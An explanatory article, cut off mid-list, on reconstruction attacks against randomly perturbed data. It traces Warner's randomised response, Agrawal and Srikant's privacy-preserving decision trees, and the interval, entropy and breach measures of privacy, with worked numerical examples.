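# Reconstruction attacks on randomly perturbed data, and why such perturbation gives no formal privacy guarantee

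## Background: training a decision tree on data the collector should not see

Random perturbation changes personal data at random before anyone analyses it, in order to protect people's privacy. A shopper who earns 50,000 might report 61,300, and a patient facing an awkward yes-or-no question might roll a die to decide whether to answer truthfully. The analyst knows the rule for making the changes but not the change made to any single value. With data from enough people, the analyst can work out how the true values are spread over the population. A reconstruction attack uses the same knowledge to try to estimate each person's true values.

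Survey statisticians had used perturbation for decades when *Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* (2000), by the IBM researchers Rakesh Agrawal and Ramakrishnan Srikant, proposed that a company could train a predictive model on records to which every customer had added random noise. Within five years, other researchers had recovered many individual values from data protected in this way. Adding noise does not by itself provide a formal guarantee, meaning a proved limit on what an attacker can learn about a person, whatever the attacker's method or prior knowledge. The search for stronger protection led to differential privacy, which provides such a guarantee by capping how much one person's record can change the probability of any output.

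### How a decision tree grows

The model that Agrawal and Srikant wanted to train was a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions that sorts people into classes. They illustrate it with six loan applicants, listed here from youngest to oldest:

| Person | Age | Salary | Credit risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 30K | High |
| 5 | 20 | 20K | High |
| 0 | 23 | 50K | High |
| 4 | 32 | 70K | Low |
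| 2 | 43 | 40K | High |
| 3 | 68 | 50K | Low |

Their tree first checks whether an applicant is under 25 and, if so, classifies them as high risk. For everyone else, it checks whether their salary is under 50K. They are high risk if it is and low risk if not. A lender can then apply the same two tests to new applicants.

A training program finds these questions one at a time. It starts with everybody in a single group, tries every threshold on every attribute, and keeps the one that leaves the two resulting groups least mixed. Then it does the same inside each group, until each consists mostly of one class. Agrawal and Srikant measure how mixed a group is with the Gini index. For a group $S$ in which class $j$ makes up a fraction $p_j$,

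$$\text{gini}(S) = 1 - \sum_j p_j^2.$$

The index is 0 when everyone in the group belongs to the same class, and with two classes it peaks at 0.5, when the group is half and half. The six applicants include four high risks and two low, so their index is 1 − (4/6)² − (2/6)² = 0.444. Now split them at age 25. The three younger applicants are all high risk, which gives 0. The three older ones are one high and two low, which gives 1 − (1/3)² − (2/3)² = 0.444. Weighting each group by its size, the split scores 3/6 × 0 + 3/6 × 0.444 = 0.222, half the starting value. A split at age 40 would score 0.417 and achieve almost nothing. (A split on salary at 50K also scores 0.222, so the program could just as well have started there.)

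The score of 0.222 depends on only four counts: three high risks and no low ones on the younger side, and one high and two low on the older side. Calculating it did not require knowing that person 3 is 68. Private training relies on this. If a collector can estimate from altered data how many people of each class fall on either side of each threshold, the program can grow a decent tree without any true records. With six people the noise would swamp the counts, but with many thousands most of it cancels out.

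### Who holds the data, and what gets out

The setting involves people with data, a collector who wants a model, and an attacker who wants to know something about a particular person. The attacker may well be the collector, an employee, or whoever ends up with the files. In Agrawal and Srikant's plan, software on the user's side, such as a browser plug-in, changes the values before they leave, because the collector should not see the originals.

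*Attaxonomy* (Cummings, Hod and colleagues, 2024), a classification of privacy attacks, distinguishes what an attacker can see of the computation (its inner steps, say, or only its result) from what the attacker knew beforehand. This prior knowledge may concern the population in general or particular rows of the dataset. In the extreme case, the attacker knows every record except one.

What an attacker sees also depends on what the collector releases. The release could be noisy records, with one altered row per person, so that person 3 appears as a low-risk applicant aged 61 earning 58K. It could be noisy statistics, computed from the true rows with noise added only to the results, such as "about 3.4 high risks under 25". Or it could be the trained model, here the two questions and perhaps the number of people behind each answer. Companies use both kinds of noise. *Productionized Fairness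 Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn checks whether its ranking systems treat racial and ethnic groups alike. LinkedIn randomises individual survey answers before any calculation, whereas a comparable system at Meta adds noise to aggregated output.

Where noise is added also determines whom people have to trust. In the central model, a trusted party holds the true data and adds noise to whatever it publishes. In the local model, each person adds noise before sending anything, so the collector never holds a true value. *What Can We Learn Privately?* (Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues, 2008) compares the two models and proves that some learning tasks need exponentially more data in the local one. A count of 1,000 people shows why the local model is noisier. A central curator adds one random number to the total. In the local model,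 the total contains 1,000 random numbers, which partly cancel but leave an error about 32 times (the square root of 1,000) as large as that of a single one. According to *Differential privacy with adjustable preservation of multivariate relationships* (2026), the local model generally requires less trust in the collector but more noise for the same level of privacy.

The central model is the more flexible of the two. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) catalogues 21 real deployments and describes the published products in this field as ranging from summary statistics to machine learning models. Some systems combine features of both models. LinkedIn, for example, applies a local-model method to survey answers it has already collected, so members still have to trust the company with the originals.

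### Warner's randomised response

The oldest local method dates from 1965, decades before data mining. People asked about something embarrassing tend to refuse or lie, so the statistician Stanley Warner proposed, in *Randomized Response*, letting them answer in a way that reveals little. Suppose everyone belongs to group A or group B. The interviewee spins a spinner that the interviewer cannot see. It points to A with probability $p$ and to B otherwise, and the interviewee says only "yes" or "no" to whether it points to their own group. Warner noted that this is mathematically the same as telling the truth with probability $p$ and lying otherwise. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with coins. The person flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and the second flip decides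 the answer, so they give the true answer with probability 0.75.

Take 1,000 people who follow the coin method, and suppose that for 300 of them the true answer is yes. About 225 of the 300 will say yes (75%), and so will about 175 of the other 700 (25%). The collector sees 400 yeses. If π is the true share, the expected share of yeses is 0.75π + 0.25(1 − π), or 0.25 + 0.5π. Setting this equal to 0.40 gives π = (0.40 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0.30. For any $p$ other than one half, and an observed share of yeses λ, the estimate is

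$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{\lambda - (1-p)}{2p - 1}.$$

At $p$ = 0.5 the denominator is zero. Everyone is then answering at random, and there is nothing to recover.

A real survey will not produce exactly 400 yeses. By Warner's formula, the typical error of the estimate here is 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if all 1,000 people had answered a direct question truthfully. The randomised survey can be more accurate if some people lie in the direct one. Warner worked out a case with 1,000 interviews and a true 60–40 split, in which one in ten of the minority falsely claims to be in the majority. The randomised survey's squared error is 0.37 times the direct survey's at $p$ = 0.8, but 3.41 times at $p$ = 0.6. These figures assume that everyone follows the spinner, which Warner left to be tested by experiment.

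The correction can also give impossible estimates. If only 220 people say yes, the formula gives −6%. Warner thought such values were unlikely in large samples, which is reasonable for a share like 30%. But *Estimating the True Distribution of Data Collected with Randomized Response* (Pinzón, ElSalamouny and colleagues, 2026) shows that when almost nobody truly holds a value, its estimated share is negative about half the time, however many people take part. This matters in practice because technology companies use methods based on randomised response to collect usage data, where a question such as "what is your home page?" has many rare answers. With more than two possible answers, each person reports the true one with a fixed probability and otherwise picks one of the others at random.

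### What one noisy answer gives away

So far the collector has learned about the group, but an attacker wants to learn about one member. We can describe what the attacker learns with two probabilities. The prior probability is how likely something is before the attacker sees the evidence, and the posterior probability is how likely it is afterwards.

Suppose an attacker knows only that 30% of people are true yeses, so the prior probability that a respondent is one is 0.30. If the respondent says yes, the posterior is 225/400, or 0.56, because 225 of the 400 people who said yes are true yeses. If the respondent says no, it is 75/600, or 0.125. Bayes' rule takes all the cases that fit the evidence and gives the share in which the claim is true.

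Someone whose true answer is yes is three times as likely to report "yes" as someone whose true answer is no (0.75 against 0.25), so a reported "yes" multiplies the odds that the true answer is yes by three, from 3:7 to 9:7. An attacker who starts out 90% sure goes from 9:1 to 27:1, or 96%. The factor is never more than three, whatever the attacker knew before. But it applies to each answer separately, so five yeses from the same person, with fresh coin flips each time, would multiply the odds by 243. That is why Agrawal and Srikant have each user alter a value once and then always return the same altered value.

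Attackers seldom start from the population average. LinkedIn's system uses a member's surname and location, together with US census tables, to compute the probability that the member belongs to each of six racial and ethnic categories. An outsider could do the same and use the resulting probabilities as a prior when interpreting further evidence.

### Variance, covariance and eigenvectors

For numeric attributes such as age and salary, the useful quantity is spread. The variance of an attribute is the average squared distance of its values from their mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, is the typical distance. The covariance of two attributes is the average, over everyone, of the product of each person's signed distances from the two means. It is positive when people who are high on one attribute tend to be high on the other, and near zero when the two have no linear relation.

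Height and arm span make a good picture, because tall people nearly always have long arms. Suppose both have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres and a covariance of 90. The covariance matrix puts the variances on the diagonal and the covariance in the other cells:

| | Height | Arm span |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 100 | 90 |
| Arm span | 90 | 100 |

If each person is plotted as a dot, with height on the horizontal axis and arm span on the vertical axis, the dots form a long, thin ellipse that rises to the right. People differ in overall size along the ellipse's length, and the variance in that direction is 100 + 90 = 190. They differ in how long their arms are for their height across its width, where the variance is only 100 − 90 = 10. The two directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the two variances are its eigenvalues. A table with thirty attributes has thirty such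 directions, and when the attributes are strongly related, a few directions account for most of the variation.

Because height and arm span are correlated, a noisy arm span also gives an attacker evidence about height. Noise that hides an attribute reasonably well when it is released alone may therefore hide it much less well when it is part of a full record.

### When an attack counts as a success

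An attacker can sometimes guess correctly without seeing the released data. An attack therefore counts as a success only if it beats the best guess that could be made without the release, by what Cummings and colleagues call the baseline attacker.

In the 1,000-person survey, an attacker who takes every answer at face value is right 75% of the time. Someone who never saw the answers could guess "no" for everybody and be right 70% of the time, so the answers improve accuracy by only five percentage points. If the true yeses made up only 10%, always guessing "no" would be right 90% of the time, and the answers would not improve on that, because even after a reported yes the posterior probability of a true yes is only 0.25 and the best guess is still "no". For an evenly divided question, the answers raise accuracy from 50% to 75%. *Revisiting Locally Differentially Private Protocols* (2025)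 therefore assumes all true values are equally likely when comparing methods, so that the score reflects the method and not the population. Counting correct guesses also misses some of what the attacker learns. In the 10% case, a reported yes raises the probability that the person's true answer is yes from 10% to 25%, but the score does not change.

For numbers, reconstruction error is usually measured by mean squared error, the average squared distance between guess and truth. Without a release, the best guess at anyone's height is the average height, and the error is the variance, 100. If everyone reports their height plus random noise that also has variance 100, an attacker who takes the reports at face value still has an error of 100. An attacker who guesses halfway between the report and the average has an error of 50, which is a typical miss of about 7 centimetres instead of 10. Both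 attackers use the same data, so the failure of one attack is little evidence that another will fail.

Researchers have not agreed on how close a guess must be to count as a reconstruction. *Data Reconstruction* (2024) reports that earlier researchers used several definitions, each suited to its own setting. A claim that an attack "recovered 80% of the records" therefore means little unless the reader knows how close a guess had to be, and how often someone without the released data would have guessed as closely.

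## 2000: Agrawal and Srikant train a tree on noisy records

Agrawal and Srikant's collector first estimates the distribution of true values in the population from the noisy records, then uses that estimate to grow a decision tree. The trees were nearly as accurate as those grown from the true records. The claim that the records stayed private had much weaker support.

### Adding the noise

Surveys of web users suggested that people would accept this. In one survey that Agrawal and Srikant cite, 17% of respondents would refuse to give data to a website even if it had privacy measures. Such measures greatly reduced the concerns of another 56%, and the remaining 27% were only mildly concerned. The scheme therefore assumes that people will give true values for some fields, altered values for others, and nothing for a few.

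A user could alter a number by reporting only the interval it falls in, such as "40K to 50K" for a salary. Agrawal and Srikant preferred additive noise, in which the user sends x + r, where x is the true value and r is a random number. They tried uniform noise, which is equally likely to take any value between −α and α, and Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. In tutorial slides on the method that Chris Clifton prepared with Srikant's help, Alice is 30, draws +35 and reports her age as 65.

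If people report only intervals, everyone in an interval looks identical, so a program cannot find a useful threshold inside it. Strong protection needs wide intervals, which make the tree worse. Noisy values still differ from one another, and the collector can correct statistically for much of the noise.

### Measuring privacy by the width of an interval

Agrawal and Srikant measured privacy by how closely someone could pin down the true value. If a collector can say with c% confidence that x lies between two numbers, the distance between those numbers is the amount of privacy at c% confidence. This is the interval privacy measure, and it gives these widths:

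| Method | 50% confidence | 95% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting an interval of width W | 0.5 × W | 0.95 × W | 0.999 × W |
| Uniform noise on [−α, α] | 0.5 × 2α | 0.95 × 2α | 0.999 × 2α |
| Gaussian noise, deviation σ | 1.34σ | 3.92σ | 6.8σ |

The entries depend only on the noise distribution. Uniform noise never moves a value by more than α, so the true value lies within a window of width 2α around the reported one, and 95% of that window gives 95% confidence. Gaussian noise stays within 1.96σ of zero 95% of the time, so the window for 95% confidence is 3.92σ wide.

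To compare attributes, Agrawal and Srikant divide the width by the attribute's range and report the result as a percentage, always at 95% confidence. Ages in their data run from 20 to 80, so "100% privacy" for age means a window 60 years wide. This requires uniform noise with α of about 31.6 years, or Gaussian noise with σ of about 15.3 years. Salaries run from 20K to 150K, so 50% privacy means a window 65K wide.

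Two kinds of noise that match at 95% confidence can differ a lot at other confidence levels. At 99.9%, the Gaussian window for age is 104 years wide and the uniform one only 63, so the paper recommends Gaussian noise for people who care about high confidence. At 50%, the Gaussian window is narrower, at about 21 years compared with 32 for uniform noise.

### Estimating how the true values spread

A histogram of noisy ages is wider and smoother than a histogram of the true ages, and it includes ages such as −5 and 110. Agrawal and Srikant used Bayes' rule to estimate the true histogram from the noisy one, which is called distribution reconstruction.

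Start with one person, who reports w. Write $f_X$ for the density of true values in the population (a curve whose area over any range gives the share of people in that range) and $f_Y$ for the density of the noise. If the person's true value is $a$, the noise must have been $w - a$. Bayes' rule then gives the density of this person's true value, given the report:

$$f(a \mid w) = \frac{f_Y(w-a)\, f_X(a)}{\int f_Y(w-z)\, f_X(z)\, dz}$$

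The numerator multiplies how common the value $a$ is by how likely the noise is to turn it into w. The denominator sums this product over every true value that could have produced w. Averaging these curves over all n people gives an estimate for the whole population.

The catch is that $f_X$ appears on the right-hand side, and $f_X$ is what the collector is trying to find. Agrawal and Srikant start by guessing that it is flat. They put the guess into the formula, get a better estimate, put that back in, and repeat:

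$$f_X^{\,j+1}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{f_Y(w_i-a)\, f_X^{\,j}(a)}{\int f_Y(w_i-z)\, f_X^{\,j}(z)\, dz}$$

A small case shows the repetition at work. Suppose each of 1,200 people has a true value of 0 or 1, and the noise is −1, 0 or +1 with equal chance. The reports come in as follows, with p standing for the current guess at the share of ones:

| Report | People | What could have produced it | Chance that the true value is 1 |
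|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 300 | 0 with noise −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 400 | 0 with noise 0, or 1 with noise −1 | p |
| 1 | 400 | 0 with noise +1, or 1 with noise 0 | p |
| 2 | 100 | 1 with noise +1 | 1 |

The two middle rows say p because both explanations need an equally likely draw of noise, so the report gives no reason to move from the current guess. Averaging over everybody gives the next guess:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{300 \times 0 + 400p + 400p + 100 \times 1}{1200} = \frac{800p + 100}{1200}$$

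Starting from p = 0.5, the next guess is 500/1,200 = 0.417. Putting 0.417 back in gives 0.361, then 0.324. Each round removes a third of the remaining error, so after ten rounds the guess is 0.254, and it converges to 0.25. That is the right answer: 900 zeros would send 300 reports each to −1, 0 and 1, while 300 ones would send 100 each to 0, 1 and 2. (The noise averages zero, so the plain average of the reports also gives 0.25 here. With more than two possible values, the average no longer determines the shape.)

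For real attributes, Agrawal and Srikant cut the range into intervals and treat every value as if it sat at the midpoint of its interval. The formula then has the same form as in the small case, with one share to update per interval:

$$\Pr{}'(X \in I_p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s} N(I_s)\, \frac{f_Y(m_s - m_p)\,\Pr(X \in I_p)}{\sum_t f_Y(m_s - m_t)\,\Pr(X \in I_t)}$$

Here $N(I_s)$ is the number of reports in interval s and $m_s$ is the interval's midpoint. Grouping the reports into intervals makes the work in each round depend on the number of intervals rather than the number of people. Agrawal and Srikant aimed for about 100 records per interval but always used between 10 and 100 intervals.

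Agrawal and Srikant stopped when a round barely changed the estimate. They had also tried adding noise to the current estimate and stopping when the result matched the reports they had received, but they found that a good match was an unreliable sign of a good estimate.

Agrawal and Srikant tested the method on two artificial distributions, one shaped like a plateau and the other like a pair of triangles. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, which gives a true value of 0.25 a 95% chance of landing between −0.24 and 0.74. The original shapes were no longer visible in the noisy histograms, but the reconstruction recovered them. Uniform noise between −0.5 and 0.5 gave similar results.

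The 2000 paper does not prove that the iteration converges, or that it converges to the true distribution. The following year two other IBM researchers, Dakshi Agrawal and Charu Aggarwal, refined the method in *On the Design and Quantification of Privacy Preserving Data Mining Algorithms* and gave a proof that it converges to the distribution under which the observed reports are most probable. ElSalamouny and Palamidessi (2019) found and repaired gaps in their theory in *Full Convergence of the Iterative Bayesian Update and Applications to Mechanisms for Privacy Protection*.

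An example from the 2019 paper shows the most serious gap. Suppose true values are 1, 2 or 3. People with a 2 report each number with probability 1/3. People with a 1 report 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and people with a 3 report them with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. A population made up entirely of 2s produces each report a third of the time, and so does a population split evenly between 1s and 3s. We can't tell the two populations apart however many reports we collect, so the estimate depends on the starting guess.

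ElSalamouny and Palamidessi (2025) later proved, in *On the Consistency and Performance of the Iterative Bayesian Update*, that the method approaches the truth when different populations always produce different patterns of reports and a couple of technical conditions hold. They checked that this covers randomised response with many possible answers and geometric noise, a whole-number relative of the noise in the 2000 scheme. On real ages with geometric noise, the repeated Bayes estimate followed the true distribution closely, while solving the equations directly, as Warner's formula does for a yes-or-no question, did badly. Researchers still use this part of the 2000 work, now on reports whose noise carries a formal privacy guarantee.

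### Growing a tree from the estimate

The program uses the reconstructed distribution to estimate the class counts it needs to choose a split. Since the reconstruction works in intervals, the program tries only the interval boundaries as thresholds.

After choosing a split, the program has to send each record to one side without access to the true values. It sorts the records by their noisy values and fills the intervals in order. Suppose six loan applicants report ages of −8, 14, 29, 41, 60 and 97, and the reconstruction estimates that three true ages lie under 25, two between 25 and 50, and one above 50. The program puts the three lowest reports in the youngest interval, including the person who reported 29, the next two in the middle, and the last one at the top. It keeps these placements in case a split deeper in the tree uses age again.

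In a footnote, Agrawal and Srikant warn against reading a person's assigned interval as an estimate of their true value. The estimate is poor, but a collector could still learn something from it, because a person near the bottom of the noisy order is more likely to be young than a person near the top.

They tried three ways of fitting the reconstruction into the growing of the tree:

- **Global** reconstructs each attribute once, at the start, from all the records together.
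- **ByClass** separates the records by class first, then reconstructs each attribute once per class.
- **Local** does the same as ByClass but repeats it at every node of the tree, on only the records that reached that node, until the groups become too small.

Global takes the least computation, but its merged distribution of ages gives only the number of applicants under 25, not how many of them are high risks. The program must therefore use the classes of whichever records the noisy order places in that group. ByClass estimates the count for each class separately. It can do this only because noise is added to every field except the class label, so the lender knows for certain who counts as a high risk.

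To classify a new customer correctly, somebody has to apply the finished tree to the customer's true values, which the customer does not want to send. Agrawal and Srikant proposed sending the tree to the customer instead. Their IBM patent, *Method and system for building a decision-tree classifier from privacy-preserving data*, describes a car seller's website that sends the model to the user's computer. The model runs there on the true age and salary and returns only a class, such as "likely to buy a sports utility vehicle", so that the site can show those cars first. The returned class is itself a true fact about the customer, computed from unaltered data, and the interval measure does not count it.

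### The experiments

Agrawal and Srikant tested this on artificial data from an existing generator. Each record had nine attributes: salary, commission, age, education level, make of car, zip code, house value, years of owning the house, and total loan amount. Each of five functions assigned the records to group A or group B, and they trained a tree to recover each function.

Function 1 puts anyone under 40 or at least 60 in group A. Function 2 combines age and salary, so group A contains people under 40 who earn 50K to 100K, people from 40 to 59 who earn 75K to 125K, and people of 60 or more who earn 25K to 75K. Function 3 adds education level. Functions 4 and 5 use weighted sums. Function 4 puts a record in group A if 0.67 × (salary + commission) − 0.2 × loan − 10K is positive.

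Each run used 100,000 training records and 5,000 test records, and the reported accuracies are averages over 10 runs. For comparison, Agrawal and Srikant trained trees on the true data and on the noisy data without correction. If their correction worked well, the corrected trees would be nearly as accurate as those trained on the true data and much more accurate than the uncorrected ones.

At 25% and 50% privacy, ByClass and Local came very close to the accuracy of trees trained on true data. At 100% privacy they stayed within 5 percentage points of that accuracy on Functions 1, 4 and 5, and within 15 points on Functions 2 and 3. Local did slightly better than ByClass but needed far more computation. Global did worse than both overall.

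Functions 2 and 3 suffered more because the tree has to find five salary thresholds exactly: 25K, 50K, 75K, 100K and 125K. At 100% privacy the noise spreads 95% of values over a window of 130K, more than five times the gap between thresholds. Small errors in the reconstruction shift the thresholds and put people in the wrong group. The good scores on Functions 4 and 5 are weaker evidence for the method than they appear. The boundary between the groups is diagonal, with equal numbers of records on each side, so even the uncorrected noisy data gave trees almost as good as the true data.

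On Function 2 at 25% privacy, the tree trained on true data did surprisingly poorly. At one node, no single question improved the separation of the groups, although two questions together would have, so the program stopped splitting there. Noise created a spurious improvement at that node, so the programs working on noisy data kept splitting and found the real pattern underneath.

At the same privacy level, uniform and Gaussian noise gave nearly equal accuracy after correction, although uniform noise hurt accuracy much more without it. Agrawal and Srikant therefore suggested choosing between them on other grounds. Gaussian noise gives wider windows at high confidence, and uniform noise may be easier to explain to users.

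These accuracy results are good, but all the data was artificial and most attributes were independent of one another. None of the experiments tested privacy. Agrawal and Srikant set the privacy level themselves and never tried to recover a true value from a noisy record.

### The argument that individual records stay private

In the abstract of their 2000 paper, Agrawal and Srikant state that the original values in individual records cannot be accurately estimated. They give their reason in the conclusion: "we reconstruct distributions, not individual records, thus preserving privacy of individual records". In the patent, they make the stronger claim that the website "cannot reconstruct original data". Neither document contains a proof of these claims.

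Agrawal and Srikant's survey of related work also mentions negative results on databases that publish statistics. The techniques proposed for such databases could not both deliver high-quality statistics and prevent exact or partial disclosure about individuals. Agrawal and Srikant answered that they needed only accurate distributions, not accurate estimates of individual values. But that does not limit what somebody else could learn from the same reports.

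Agrawal and Srikant's reconstruction first computes a curve for each person, showing how likely each true value is given that person's report, and then averages the curves. An attacker would want to calculate exactly these individual curves. The collector keeps only the average, but nothing prevents the collector from keeping them all. Whether individuals are safe then depends on how wide the curves are, which the paper does not report.

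In the 1,200-person case, some of the curves have no width, because the 300 people who reported −1 certainly have a true value of 0 and the 100 who reported 2 certainly have a true value of 1. A third of the people therefore lose all privacy. Yet the interval measure gives a width of 2 at 100% confidence, twice the distance between the only two possible values.

The same happens with ages. As evidence of privacy, Agrawal and Srikant write in the patent that in one experiment nobody could place any record's age within a range narrower than 60 years at 95% confidence. Uniform noise at that level has α = 31.6, so it lies between −31.6 and 31.6. A 20-year-old who draws −31 reports −11. Nobody in the data is younger than 20, so the true age must lie between 20 and 20.6. Reports that extreme are rare, but if ages spread evenly from 20 to 80, about 3.5% of people will report an age below 0 or above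 100, and each of those reports narrows the person's age to a range of less than 12 years.

The measure misses this because the only randomness it considers is the noise. Evfimievski defines it formally in *Randomization in Privacy Preserving Data Mining*. For every fixed true value, a window around the report must contain that value with at least the stated probability. This definition leaves out the range of possible ages, the distribution that the collector has just reconstructed, and whatever else an attacker knows.

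Gaussian noise never rules out an age completely, but a report can still be strong evidence. With σ = 15.3, a 20-year-old is about 2,200 times as likely as an 80-year-old to report an age of 20, and about 6 million times as likely to report −11. This factor has no upper limit, whereas in the coin-flip survey it was at most three. Proving a limit on what an attacker can learn would require a cap on this factor, or on something like it, and "100% privacy" does not provide one.

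The scheme also adds noise, reconstructs distributions and computes privacy levels separately for each attribute, such as age, salary or commission. But when attributes are related, as height and arm span are, one can help reveal the other. Even the artificial data had such a link between salary and commission, since anyone earning 75K or more got no commission and everyone else got between 10K and 75K.

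Suppose a user at 100% privacy reports a commission of 75K. The noise on commission has a standard deviation of about 19K, so a person with no commission would report a value that high only if the noise were almost four standard deviations above zero, which happens roughly once in 20,000 tries. An attacker can therefore be more than 99% sure that the user earns a commission, and so has a salary between 20K and 75K. The privacy measure implies a salary window of 130K, but the attacker has narrowed it to 55K without using the reported salary.

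More noise would hide such links, but the tree needs them. Function 2 cannot be learned without the relationship between age and salary. According to Clifton's slides, decision trees work on noisy data because randomisation weakens correlations without destroying them. An attacker can also use the remaining correlations. Three years later Kargupta, Datta and colleagues, in *On the Privacy Preserving Properties of Random Data Perturbation Techniques*, used the structure that remains in noisy data to filter out much of the noise and estimate individual values.

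## 2001 to 2003: three attempts to measure how much noise hides

The interval measure of 2000 depended only on the noise. Within a year Agrawal and Aggarwal had found an example in which it overstated privacy by a factor of two or more, and they proposed measuring how much information a report reveals on average. In *Limiting privacy breaches in privacy preserving data mining* (2003), Evfimievski, Gehrke and Srikant objected that an average can hide rare but total disclosures, and proposed limiting the worst case instead. Srikant had helped start the line of work they were criticising.

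### A gap in the data

In Agrawal and Aggarwal's example, an attribute's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for half the population and between 4 and 5 for the other half. Each person adds uniform noise between −1 and 1, so the interval measure gives a width of 2 at 100% confidence.

If someone reports 0.7, the noise alone would allow a true value anywhere from −0.3 to 1.7. But nobody has a value below 0 or between 1 and 4, so the true value must be between 0 and 1. The same reasoning works for every report, because people in the lower interval report values between −1 and 2, people in the upper interval report values between 3 and 6, and those ranges don't overlap. An attacker can therefore always place the true value within a range of length 1, and often a shorter one. For example, if someone reports −0.5, the true value must be between 0 and 0.5.

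The attacker has to know about the gap, but can learn about it from the scheme's output. The scheme is designed to reconstruct the distribution, and with enough reports the reconstructed histogram will show two blocks with nothing between them.

Agrawal and Aggarwal's refined reconstruction helps both the analyst and the attacker. It uses expectation maximisation (EM), a general method for estimating a distribution when some of the data, here the true values, is missing. Its rounds work much like those of the 2000 version, but that version evaluated the noise density only at the distance between interval midpoints. The EM version uses the probability that the noise turns a value from anywhere in an interval into the reported value. Evfimievski describes it as somewhat more accurate.

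In the earlier case of 1,200 people with true values of 0 or 1, the 800 people who reported 0 or 1 contribute nothing to the estimate, because a report of 0 and a report of 1 each have probability 1/3 whatever the share of ones in the population. The estimate of 0.25 is the 100 reports of 2 divided by the 400 reports of 2 or −1. Everything the collector learns about the population therefore comes from the 400 people whose reports reveal their true values with certainty.

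Agrawal and Aggarwal measure the loss in a reconstruction as half the area between the true and the estimated density. The loss is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 when the two densities don't overlap. More noise raises both privacy and loss. More data lowers the loss, and with very large samples the loss of the EM estimate is close to zero. A collector with a lot of data should therefore assume that an attacker knows the distribution too.

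In 2003, the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim gave an example of noise that has a large variance but hides nothing. Suppose each person has a secret bit, 0 or 1, and adds either +1,000 or −1,000 to it with equal chance. The noise has a variance of a million, and judging from the noise alone, a window certain to contain the true value must be 2,000 wide. But 1,000 is even, so adding or subtracting it doesn't change whether a number is odd or even. A person with a 0 reports 1,000 or −1,000, and a person with a 1 reports 1,001 or −999, so anyone who sees the report can tell which bit the person has.

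### Entropy, or how much a report gives away on average

Agrawal and Aggarwal wanted a measure that starts from what the attacker knows about the population. They used differential entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty about a number. For an attribute $A$ with density $f_A$, it is

$$h(A) = -\int f_A(a)\,\log_2 f_A(a)\,da.$$

If the values spread evenly over an interval of length $a$, the entropy is $\log_2 a$. Agrawal and Aggarwal define the privacy of an attribute as $\Pi(A) = 2^{h(A)}$, which turns the entropy back into a length. An attribute with privacy 2 is as uncertain as one spread evenly over an interval of length 2. The attribute with the gap has entropy 1 and therefore privacy 2, even though its values run from 0 to 5, because the empty stretch adds no uncertainty.

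A report $Z$ reduces the uncertainty about the true value $X$. The conditional entropy $h(X \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains, averaged over all reports, and the reduction $I(X;Z) = h(X) - h(X \mid Z)$ is the mutual information between the two, measured in bits. The share of privacy lost is then

$$P(X \mid Z) = 1 - \frac{2^{h(X \mid Z)}}{2^{h(X)}} = 1 - 2^{-I(X;Z)}.$$

For the attribute with the gap, Agrawal and Aggarwal put the mutual information at 5/4 bits. That makes the loss $1 - 2^{-5/4}$, or 58%, and leaves a privacy of 0.84. Evfimievski repeats these figures, but they are slightly off. Half of all reports fall between 0 and 1 or between 4 and 5, and these leave a window of length exactly 1, which has an entropy of 0. The other half leave a shorter window of some length $t$, and longer windows are proportionally more common than shorter ones. The average entropy over this half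 is

$$\int_0^1 2t \log_2 t \, dt = -0.72,$$

so the average over everybody is −0.36. The mutual information is therefore 1.36 bits, the loss is 61%, and the remaining privacy is 0.78. (Someone who takes natural logarithms at this step gets −0.25 in place of −0.36, and from there the published figures.)

Either way the remaining privacy is below 1, as it should be, and far below the 2 that the interval measure gives. The measure also handles the even-number trick correctly: if half the population has a 1, the report gives one bit of information about a one-bit secret, so none of the secret stays hidden. Dwork and Nissim, then both at Microsoft, noted in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* that this measure, unlike the interval one, accounts for an attacker who knows the distribution and "facts of life", such as that ages cannot be negative.

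### What an average hides

Evfimievski raised the problem with averages in his 2002 survey, using the same attribute. Suppose people don't want to disclose that their value is 0.01 or less. Before any report, the probability that a person's value is this low is 0.5%. If the report falls between −1 and −0.99, the true value can't be more than 0.01, so the probability rises to 100%.

Such reports are rare, because a person must have a value at the very bottom of the range and also draw noise at the very bottom of its range. The probability of both is 0.0000125, or 1 in 80,000. Among 10 million customers, this will happen to about 125, too few to change an average over all of them much.

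The problem is clearer in a more extreme scheme, where a website publishes each user's true answer to a yes-or-no question with probability 1 in 1,000 and otherwise publishes nothing. If yes and no are equally common, the mutual information is 0.001 bits and the privacy loss is 0.07%, which suggests strong privacy. Yet with a million users, the site reveals the true answers of about a thousand people. Dwork and Nissim similarly object that low mutual information permits complete breaches that happen "with low but significant frequency".

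Evfimievski also points out that the total number of bits doesn't show which facts about a user are now certain. In the example with the gap, every report reveals whether the true value is in the upper or the lower interval, which accounts for one of the 1.36 bits. A user who cares mainly about that fact has lost the privacy that matters most to them.

### Shopping baskets and privacy breaches

The alternative came from work on shopping baskets. A retailer wants to know which products people often buy together, and each customer wants to hide their own basket. Suppose each customer keeps every item with probability 20% and otherwise replaces it with a random item from the catalogue. About four-fifths of the data is then random, which seems to protect customers well.

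Evfimievski calculates how many randomised baskets contain three particular products, in a case with 10 million baskets of 10 items each from a catalogue of 10,000 items. Before randomisation, 1% of the baskets contain all three products and another 5% contain exactly two of them.

- Of the 100,000 baskets that had all three, 0.2³ keep all three, which is 800 baskets.
- Of the 500,000 that had two, a basket must keep both and also draw the missing one at random. That happens in about 13.
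- The remaining 9.4 million baskets produce about one more.

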